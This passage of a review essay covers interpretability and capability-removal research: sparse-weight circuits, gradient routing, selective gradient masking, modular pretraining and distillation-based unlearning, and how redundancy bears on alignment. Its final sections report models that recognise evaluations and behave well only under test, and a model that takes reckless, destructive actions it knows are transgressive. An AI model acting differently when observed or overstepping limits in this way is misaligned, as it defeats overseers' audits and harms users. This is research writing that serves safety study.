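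Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the model should continue with "him". One model chose correctly 89% of the time when the two people had different genders and 81% of the time when they had the same one. Drori ran the pruning 100 times using only sentences with different genders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when the genders matched. They presumably used a shortcut, choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. The full model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it usually got sentences with matching genders right.

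The rescaling that can look like self-repair can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. If a hundred nodes each contribute a little to the right answer, a few may look sufficient once the others are switched off, because normalisation amplifies what they add. Pruning could therefore find a small circuit for a behaviour that the network computes redundantly. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

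Drori acknowledges that these results count against the pruning method but provide little evidence about sparse training itself. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. In Drori's models, using averages gave larger and possibly more faithful circuits. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model. One reader of Drori's post suggested ablating random or deliberately difficult subsets of the excluded nodes, so that a circuit couldn't succeed by relying on their errors to cancel.

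### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when each weight matters, without using pruning. They set one nonzero weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those tokens. For one weight in the Python model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

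To test a rule, they keep the weight at zero everywhere except where the rule applies. If $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss with the weight at zero everywhere, and $L_{\text{rule}}$ the loss with the weight restored where the rule applies, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{L_{\text{rule}}-L_0}{L_{\text{off}}-L_0}$$

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only on tokens where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and restoring the weight on all other tokens instead recovers no more than 0.25. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all tokens, since a rule that is nearly always true would explain nothing.

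The strictest results required rules to work reliably on ten fresh samples of text:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The gap between them is evidence that sparse training makes individual parts easier to understand, and this evidence doesn't depend on the pruning method. But even in the best model, most nonzero weights lacked a reliable rule. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to meaning would fail the test even if it had a simple role. A rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it does, and someone editing the network would need to know both.

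### Reading a dense model through a sparse one

If sparse models are too expensive to deploy, researchers could deploy a dense model and use a sparse one to interpret it. Gao and colleagues tried this with "bridges", which translate between the activations of the two models before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has one map from dense to sparse and another back. They trained the bridges and the sparse model together, so that the translations are accurate and a hybrid that switches from one model to the other partway through still predicts like the dense model.

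In their first experiment, both models had four layers. The sparse model had a channel that recorded whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark, changed the sparse channel to its single-mark value, and sent the translated change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker when they made a similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon.

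This shows that the sparse channel corresponds to something the dense model can use, but not that a robust dense model can be fully read this way. Bridge training compares the two models while both are intact, when a dormant backup does nothing. The sparse model could therefore match the dense model closely and contain no trace of its backups. A better test would ablate part of the dense model, translate the damaged activations, and check whether the sparse model predicts the recovery. Gao and colleagues also changed activations for particular prompts, which is much easier than editing weights to change a behaviour in every context.

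Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work directly on the weights of an existing dense model. They replace a weight matrix $W$ with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. For an input $h$, the layer's output becomes

$$hW \approx \sum_i (h\cdot a_i)\,b_i$$

Each term is a unit that reads a few channels, listed in $a_i$, and writes to a few others, listed in $b_i$. Researchers can keep or ablate each unit separately, as they would a neuron.

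Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in GPT-2 small with new units. The resulting circuits had fewer connections than those from two methods that train a separate replacement, and they preserved the model's predictions equally well. Fitting the units took less than 1% of the data those methods needed. The same pattern held for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which is far larger than any weight-sparse transformer. Splitting the GPT-2 matrix exactly into dense factors gave larger circuits, so the advantage came from the sparse connections.

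Replacing a whole model is harder because small errors accumulate. After Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, they had to retrain the nonzero values to bring the loss down from 3.90 to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch on over 100 times as much text reached about the same loss, though their replacement method started from a model that was already trained in the ordinary way. They retrained the model to predict text, not to copy GPT-2, so its circuits may differ from those in the original.

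They also used what one sparse unit reads to edit the original dense matrix so that it favoured "down" over "left" after the prompt "The opposite of up is". For the same effect, this edit disturbed seven unrelated prompts less than a common retraining method did. But a simpler edit that used the layer's activation on the prompt, much as ROME uses a key, disturbed them even less, so sparse units offered no advantage over a direct edit on this one example.

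Some kinds of interpretation may not need sparse weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models describe activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. That could make circuits less work to trace, but it doesn't remove the dense connections between neurons or the backups.

### Training for modules

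An alternative to limiting the number of connections is to encourage the network during training to form modules, which are groups of components that do separate jobs. These methods mostly let training determine which components do which job, whereas gradient routing assigns chosen capabilities to chosen components.

One approach gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) cites earlier evidence that this causes neurons to cluster and makes diagrams of the network easier to interpret. The paper extends the approach to networks that learn by trial and error. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), modules compete to process each input. The network was as accurate as an ordinary one, and its modules specialised in different groups of inputs. But only a few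 layers were modular, so the experiment couldn't show whether whole circuits would separate.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning made the weights of a vision transformer more modular but not its computation. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tested a training penalty that encourages related neurons to sit near one another. The penalty concentrated circuits but didn't make single neurons more specific to one category. Concentrated circuits could still help an editor, who could change a group of neurons without needing a clear label for each one. But the test measured whether a group was enough to produce a prediction, which doesn't rule out backups elsewhere in the network.

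### Are sparse networks more fragile?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's experiment is the closest thing to a fault test, although they designed it for another purpose. Zeroing one nonzero weight raised the loss by at least 0.0001 much more often in the sparse models than in the dense ones. None of the weights they sampled from Pythia-70m had an effect that large. Each nonzero weight therefore matters more in a sparse network, as the trade-off predicts.

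These averages can hide serious damage on a few tokens. If a weight matters for only one token in 1,000, an average rise in loss of 0.0004 is a rise of 0.4 on that token, which cuts the right answer's probability by about a third.

But sparse networks also have fewer weights that can fail. Suppose a circuit needs all $n$ of its weights and each fails independently with probability $p$. The chance that the circuit breaks is

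$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each weight is lost independently with probability $p = 0.001$ and every weight is essential, a circuit of 9 weights breaks 0.9% of the time and one of 144 weights breaks 13.4% of the time. The larger circuit may still be safer if it can lose several weights without harm. The single-weight results suggest that dense networks do tolerate such losses better, but not by enough to tell whether this outweighs having more weights to lose.

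Bit flips complicate the comparison further. If the hardware stores a sparse matrix's zeros, most flips would hit one of them. In float16, flipping the top exponent bit of a zero produces 2, while the same flip usually makes an ordinary weight far larger than that. Flipping any other bit of a zero produces a value below 0.01. A new connection of strength 2 could still do harm, but software that knows which weights should be zero could find and reset it. Hardware that stores only the nonzero weights would also have to store their positions, and a flip in a stored position would put the weight in the wrong place in the matrix.

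Gao and colleagues' necessity results don't settle the question either. They imply that the rest of the network can't fully replace a circuit when all of its nodes are frozen at once, which should encourage anyone who wants to delete a capability. But a random fault usually damages only one part, and a circuit can pass the necessity test while containing duplicates that would take over from that part. Li and Subramani also found that most of the circuits they extracted from ordinary models were necessary for their tasks, so passing the test isn't unique to sparse models.

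Yan and colleagues trained a sparse model from scratch and found that the circuit selected for a task wasn't always necessary. On two of four tasks, ablating it did almost no harm and sometimes slightly improved the score. Backups may have compensated for the loss, or the ranking method may have chosen the wrong nodes. About 68% of the model's weights were zero and its activations weren't sparse, so the result doesn't carry over to the much sparser models of Gao and colleagues.

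The evidence on adversarial inputs consists of a few attacks that Gao and colleagues built by hand. Long lists also fooled dense models, so that weakness isn't specific to sparse networks. If overlapping features make networks vulnerable, sparse training might help, because it leaves fewer connections through which a change to one feature can affect another. Testing this would require running the same automated attacks on sparse and dense models with equal loss and comparing how much the input must change before each model fails.

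## Can only the parts that must be editable be kept separate?

Training can confine a chosen capability to known parameters, at least when the capability is a broad field of knowledge that developers name in advance. They can then delete those parameters without reducing redundancy in the rest of the network. This compromise between robustness and editability doesn't require sparse weights throughout the network, and it suits removing whole capabilities better than correcting single facts. It works only if no copy of the capability forms outside the chosen parameters.

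The standard of comparison is data filtering, which removes unwanted text before training so that the model never learns from it. But developers must then train a separate model for anyone who should have the capability that text teaches, and any unwanted text that the filter misses trains the whole network.

### Deciding where each example is learned

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed a way to control which parts of a network learn from which examples. In ordinary training, the network makes a prediction, and backpropagation computes the gradients, which measure how changing each parameter would affect the error. The gradients determine how every parameter is updated. Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the example's label, where 1 lets a gradient through and 0 blocks it. The prediction still uses the whole network.

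To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues used three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: train on all the text, but on chosen words in the unwanted examples, reduce the learning rate of those layers' original parameters, sometimes to below zero. The new neurons then do most of the learning.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons and train briefly on ordinary text to repair any damage.

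One test compared gradient routing with filtering unwanted examples out of the training data, using a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted examples were the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When all of these stories were labelled, filtering was the most resistant to relearning. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of what the model had learned from these stories than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of them. However, gradient routing made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

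In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, evidently because the rest of the network had come to depend on them for ordinary work. After 32 steps of repair and a brief attempt to reteach virology, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, compared with 0.03 on general text, so the separation was real but partial.

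### Rehearsing the deletion

Those results are from 2024, and later methods prevent this dependence during training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, published a method called selective gradient masking in December 2025. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each of its 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. How the model learned from an article depended on its label:

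| Article | Forward pass (making the prediction) | Backward pass (learning from it) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Uses the whole network | Updates only the reserved region |
| Unlabelled | Uses the whole network | Updates everything |
| Labelled as something else | Sets the reserved region to zero | Updates only the rest |

For an article labelled as biology, the computer calculates every gradient in the normal way and then discards those outside the region. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, the update is

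$$\theta_{\text{region}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{region}}-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_{\text{region}}},\qquad \theta_{\text{rest}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{rest}}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the size of the step. Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations instead. Those gradients pass back through the network, so blocking them also disturbs learning in earlier layers. Their version also let unwanted text change the matrices that write to the residual stream.

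In the bottom row of the table, the switch sets the region to zero during training on ordinary text. The rest of the network has to handle that text alone, so it can't come to depend on neurons that developers will later remove. This training also doesn't encourage the rest to build a backup for biology, because a backup seldom helps with ordinary text. In the top row, the gradient mask stops labelled biology articles from training the rest of the network, which the switch alone wouldn't prevent. The mask alone wouldn't be enough either, because ordinary functions could still develop in the region.

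Unlike dropout, selective masking always removes the same region, and only on ordinary text. The network therefore learns to handle ordinary text, but not biology, without that region.

A biology article mislabelled as non-biology trains only the part of the network that developers intend to keep, which can defeat the purpose of the switch. The method therefore uses this treatment only for text with a reliable label. In the Wikipedia experiment, a random tenth of the non-biology articles received it, and the rest were treated as unlabelled.

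### Why unlabelled examples drift to the region

Unlabelled biology articles can update every parameter, but they mostly train the reserved region. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Labelled examples first create useful features in the region. Those features then help predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct.

The size of the effect follows from how language models learn. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of $p$, the gradient on that word's logit has size $1-p$. If the region has already learned to predict a biological term with probability 0.9, the gradient is only 0.1, compared with 0.5 if the model had given the term a probability of 0.5, so training does little to make the rest of the model learn the term again.

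Absorption can extend beyond the routed words. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one channel of the residual stream, that channel also became associated with "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas". Absorption failed in an older design that kept the unwanted module switched off on unlabelled text. This would be expected if a module must take part in a prediction to absorb what the model learns from it.

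Shilov and colleagues measured how much escapes. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled text contained 144 million, so the leakage was

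$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%$$

A filter that missed the same text would have 100% leakage by this definition. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The true figure may be higher. Deleting a region can make a model assign unreasonably low probabilities to certain words, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments but not in this one. English and Spanish also have fairly distinct vocabularies, so they should be easier to separate than biology and medicine.

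Their direct evidence for the mechanism is also mixed. Spanish text produced much larger updates in the reserved region than English text did. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages, which seems hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

### How it compares with filtering

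For the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, since those articles contain some biology. To make the losses easier to interpret, they worked out how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. As a share of the ordinary model's full training, the results were:

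| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | About 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | About 5% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

Lower numbers are better in the biology column, and higher numbers are better in the other two. General knowledge exceeds 100% with the filters because the time saved goes to other articles. Selective masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 to 6%.

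The deletion was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched the ordinary model's. This took 92 million tokens of biology after either selective masking or the strict filter, 85 million after the weak filter, and only 13 million after RMU, a 2024 method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text. Selective masking outlasted the weak filter partly because it had left a slightly worse model overall. When the selectively masked and weakly filtered models had equal general knowledge, they took about the same number of steps to retrain. The selectively masked model's loss on biology also fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge may have been only superficially removed.

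Another drawback of strong isolation was that even before the deletion, the full model knew biology only as well as an ordinary model given 15% of the training. The region was evidently too small for the model to learn a whole subject well, so the method worked partly because the model never learned much biology. With a larger region and looser masks, the full model reached 70%, and deletion reduced that to 12%. A developer who wants to give trusted users a capable version therefore has to accept less complete removal for everyone else.

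### A core with several modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several capabilities at once. They add small MLP modules beside each layer's main MLP, which they call the core. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_i$ is the core or one of the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. On ordinary text the modules are usually off, but training sometimes turns one on at random, so the core learns to work both with and without them. On specialised text, the matching module always learns and the core learns only part of the time.

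In models with 800 million parameters, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each had their own module. One training run produced results close to those of five models trained separately on filtered data, with a fifth of the compute. The modules also worked together when several were on, although they were never all on at once during training.

Localisation again did better than filtering when labels were missing. With half of the training data unlabelled, the model's performance on the deleted capabilities matched that of an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computation, compared with 85% after filtering. The 60% figure is still high, partly because much of a model's skill at predicting virology papers is general skill with language, which no method should remove.

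Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and their method's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed subjects widened with size, presumably because larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, since each was trained only once and one result did not fit the trend.

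### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All of these methods start before the model has learned anything. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, an October preprint, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to separate hazardous knowledge in models that already have it. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks the highest-scoring experts in each layer for every token.

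They begin by finding the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. They copy eight of these in each layer and call the copies target experts. They also weaken the originals by multiplying their weights by 0.3 to 0.7. Training then follows an update rule like that of selective masking:

$$\text{parameters updated}=\begin{cases}\text{target experts and routers} & \text{on hazardous text}\\ \text{original experts and routers} & \text{on general text}\end{cases}$$

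Attention and the other shared parts stay frozen. On general text, a routing mask changes the router's score $r_i$ for expert $i$ to

$$\tilde r_i=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } i \text{ is a target expert}\\ r_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so the router can never choose a target expert. The finished model has no labels to go by, so two further penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the target experts and keep general text away from them.

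In four of their six experiments, Jin and colleagues set the target experts' learning rate to zero, so hazardous text trained only the routers. Training didn't move the hazardous knowledge in those experiments. The copies already had it, and the method relied on the originals losing it.

The last step is to delete the target experts and apply RMU lightly to what remains. Jin and colleagues measured the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. For biology, the scores were:

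| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Target experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| As above, but with the experts restored for fine-tuning and deleted again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

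Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed, undid most of what RMU had achieved alone. The best results came from fine-tuning with the target experts still in place, because the router sent related text to them, and removing them afterward also removed what they had learned. Results were better for cybersecurity, with scores of 27% to 34% after the full procedure, though the original models also scored lower on that test.

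Much of the hazardous knowledge nevertheless stayed outside the target experts. Deleting these experts removed only about a sixth to a third of the score above chance. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning without the experts then restored the score almost exactly to its level before RMU. The same fine-tuning raised the original models' scores by about a point at most, so it probably recovered knowledge that RMU had hidden and taught very little.

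This matters for publicly released models. Anyone who downloads one won't have the target experts, so further fine-tuning may recover more than the 42.8% in the table suggests. Jin and colleagues stopped their comparison at release and didn't fine-tune on hazardous text, which someone trying to restore the knowledge would do.

They also tested the effect of switching off the target experts on general text, using Intern-S2. With the router penalties, switching them off lowered the score after deletion from 65.9% to 64.3%. Without the penalties, it raised the score from 68.4% to 70.2%. These are small differences between single training runs, so they provide little evidence that the switch removes existing backups, which seems much harder than preventing them from forming.

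### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation, which trains one network to copy another's outputs, can deal with backups without anyone having to find them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a model of 100 million parameters that had learned English and Korean, and trained it to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean until the two behaved almost identically. When they taught both models Korean, the one that had learned it before did so much faster. But a network that started with random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs later learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it.

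This is probably because a dormant mechanism doesn't affect the outputs, so a new network trained to copy those outputs doesn't learn it. The mechanism can survive in the old network through any amount of training on outputs that already look right.

In practice, a developer would suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method and then distil the result. Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. They set its weights to

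$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. At $\alpha=0$ the suppressed model is unchanged, and at $\alpha=1$ nothing of it remains. More damage gave more resistance to relearning but needed more repair. At the strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, with 60 to 80% of the computation of retraining and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. That result comes from small models that had to lose a language or a type of arithmetic.

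The copy can only be as good as the model it copies. Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. After RMU, the model had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. After another method, the figures were 80% and 1.3%. The copy of the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the copy made after the other method.

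Distillation lets developers wait until after training to choose what to remove, without knowing where it is in the network. The new network can also develop its own redundancy. But distillation produces no module that developers could restore for trusted users, and it adds far more computation than selective masking, which causes a 5 to 6% slowdown.

### Choosing and separating capabilities

Selective masking and the modules of Roland and colleagues require developers to name a capability before the main training begins. If developers discover a dangerous skill later, they have to train again or use a method for finished models. Adding more modules helps only with skills that developers can foresee and label. On synthetic stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of separate topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of text fixed, and removal became only modestly less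 complete. But story topics are much easier to list than the skills of a general-purpose model.

Related skills may not separate at all. With selective masking, the Wikipedia model lost over a third of its effective training in medicine, chemistry and environment. Similarly, when Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. Biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the decline.

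Some of this loss is probably unavoidable. Understanding vaccines requires knowledge that is also useful for making a pathogen, and neither filtering nor localisation can remove a fact for one use and keep it for the other. Cloud and colleagues argue that localisation could still offer a better trade-off than filtering by isolating a narrower skill. The results for medicine and chemistry partly support this, since selective masking removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter and did less harm to these neighbouring fields.

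A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is, because the remaining network can still use information in the prompt.

### Is the remaining network still robust?

The main experiments in these five studies measure how robust the deletion is to relearning. They don't test whether the remaining network withstands hardware faults, noisy inputs or adversarial inputs.

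A control experiment by Jin and colleagues comes closest to a fault test. In Intern-S2, they removed eight of the 256 original experts in each layer at random. Averaged over five random choices, the biology score fell from 79.4% to 78.9% and the MMLU score from 83.2% to 82.4%. The model could therefore lose a random 3% of its original experts with little harm. But the target experts were still in place, so the experiment doesn't show how much spare capacity was left after they were deleted.

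There is some reason for optimism. The region that Shilov and colleagues deleted contained under 2% of the MLP neurons and about 3% of the attention heads, and the rest of the model had trained to work without it. The method does not discourage duplication within the rest of the model. Applying RMU afterwards is more worrying because it alters weights that the model keeps.

Testing this would take fairly few resources. Researchers could take an ordinary model, a filtered model and a model with its region deleted, all with the same loss on general text, and expose them to the same bit flips, corrupted prompts and adversarial prompts. If the third model did no worse than the others, developers could make chosen capabilities removable without making the rest of the network more fragile.

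## Which matters more for alignment, robustness or editability?

Editability matters more for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, when the harmful behaviour comes from the model itself and its developer controls the weights. Robustness matters more when someone else is trying to bypass or remove a safeguard. Redundancy can help or hurt alignment because it protects whatever is redundant, whether that is a refusal to help with a cyberattack or the knowledge needed to carry one out.

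| Case | What is redundant | Effect of redundancy | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accidental fault disables part of the model | The safeguard | Helps if the parts fail separately | Robustness to faults |
| A malicious input tries to get past a safeguard | The safeguard | Irrelevant if the parts are exact copies, helps if they make different mistakes | Robustness to adversarial inputs |
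| An outsider changes the weights to remove a safeguard | The safeguard | Helps | Robustness to edits |
| A developer wants to remove a harmful tendency | The harmful tendency | Hurts | Editability |
| An auditor must certify that the tendency is gone | The harmful tendency | Hurts | Interpretability |

### Faults and malicious inputs

A fault is most dangerous when it disables a safeguard but leaves the model's abilities intact. Suppose one component lets a model write malware, another makes it refuse, and each independently fails 10% of the time. Then the model loses the safeguard but keeps the ability 9% of the time. Giving the ability three copies raises this to 10%. Giving the safeguard three copies as well lowers it to 0.1%. Redundancy in the safeguard therefore matters much more than redundancy in the ability. However, error-correcting memory and checksums can guard against most of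 these faults from outside the network, so faults alone are a weak reason to accept duplication inside it.

Malicious inputs are harder to guard against. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a huge number of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) are possible, and that developers can find them only by trial and error. Exact copies of a safeguard don't help against jailbreaks.

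Redundancy makes harmful knowledge harder to block, because if a model can recall a dangerous fact in several ways, a safeguard that blocks one may miss a request that triggers another. Deleting the knowledge would protect against every prompt that doesn't supply it, so editability can also make a model robust to malicious inputs.

Better resistance to jailbreaks doesn't have to come from duplication, either. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentions new training techniques. The overview doesn't suggest that Astra has more redundant safeguards.

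### Who can change the weights?

An outsider can edit a model only if its weights have been published or stolen. In some models trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, a small group of neurons seems to suppress the answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), a news report on research from an Anthropic fellowship programme. That finding doesn't cover training a model to refuse requests. But if any safeguard depended on so few neurons, its developer could easily inspect and update it, and an outsider with the weights could also easily delete it.

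Ideally, a safeguard would be redundant and a dangerous capability would be confined to one place. Ordinary training may produce the opposite. A model encounters most subjects in many documents throughout its main training, while safety training usually comes later and is shorter. The capability therefore has more chance to spread through the network. This is a plausible guess, but nobody seems to have measured the redundancy of a safeguard and of the capability it restrains in the same model.

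Training methods that make capabilities removable could bring a developer closer to the best arrangement, but a dangerous capability and the safeguard against it may not separate completely. A model needs some knowledge of cyberattacks to recognise a request for help with one, so deleting that knowledge might also weaken the safeguard. A weaker safeguard would matter less if the model could no longer give much help with an attack.

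Redundancy makes a safeguard harder for attackers to remove, but also harder for the developer to correct when it is wrong. If a model refuses legitimate medical questions, the developer has to correct every mechanism that produces the refusal. Retraining the whole model partly avoids this problem, but an outsider with the weights and enough computing power could also retrain it to remove the safeguard, so redundancy would not make the safeguard permanent.

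### Removing a tendency and proving that it is gone

Developers have some advantages over outsiders because they can plan for removal before training or copy the wanted behaviour into a fresh network afterwards. But planning ahead works best for capabilities with their own subject matter, such as virology, where developers can label the relevant documents in advance. A tendency to cheat on difficult tasks has no such body of documents.

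Removal can also fail for reasons other than redundancy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it. As Infobae reports, they tested 23 public versions of models that had undergone unlearning on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The models' accuracy had fallen towards chance. Shone and Dunlap then ranked the possible answers by the probability that each model gave to their text. In 14 of the 23, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

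Some of the unlearning methods appeared to let the model work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. In those cases the original mechanism survives, so the knowledge persists without a backup, and unlearning could fail in the same way in a network with no redundancy. The study didn't test whether the 14 models could help anyone carry out an attack, and it didn't include Anthropic's commercial models.

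An auditor faces a harder task than a developer, because certifying that a tendency is gone means ruling out every mechanism that could produce it. Ordinary testing can only limit how often the behaviour occurs. If a model misbehaves at a rate $r$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If a model acts harmfully in 0.1% of uses, the chance of seeing no harmful actions in 3,000 tests is about 5%. After 3,000 clean tests, an auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. But a rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 1,000 harmful actions in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

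That assumption has already failed in practice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment rate unexpectedly dropped to 0% in Anthropic's tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

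This technique worked less clearly on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. The suppression made the model mention being tested less often, but had less effect on awareness that the model didn't put into words. The model may represent this awareness in several ways, so suppressing one leaves the others. Or the researchers may have suppressed the tendency to talk about tests more than the awareness itself.

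The increase in misaligned behaviour has two possible explanations. The model may behave worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, or suspecting a test may be one of the ways it recognises misuse. If the second is right, the researchers disabled part of a safeguard while trying to make the audit more realistic.

### Why redundancy can make detection easier

An auditor who only wants to find a harmful tendency may benefit from its redundancy. Suppose three active mechanisms can each produce the tendency, and an auditor finds each with probability 0.8, independently. The chance of finding all three, as deletion requires, is only 51%, but the chance of finding at least one, which is enough to raise an alarm, is

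$$1-0.2^3=99.2\%$$

Redundancy therefore makes the tendency harder to delete and easier to detect. It also makes certification harder, because one undiscovered mechanism makes the certificate wrong. Detection is no easier if the extra mechanisms are dormant backups, which do little until someone disables the main one. A sensible auditor would repeat the search after every attempted removal.

Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring a model, modifying it and predicting its behavior as separate goals of interpretability research. Recent audits have mostly concerned monitoring and diagnosis, where redundancy does the least harm. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the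 activity from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model had an unstated belief that it was being tested.

A description can help reconstruct the activity and still be misleading, since training doesn't directly reward truthful explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026), which relies on similar evidence, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This evidence helps developers diagnose the problem, but it doesn't give them a component they could safely delete.

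### Is a complete explanation attainable?

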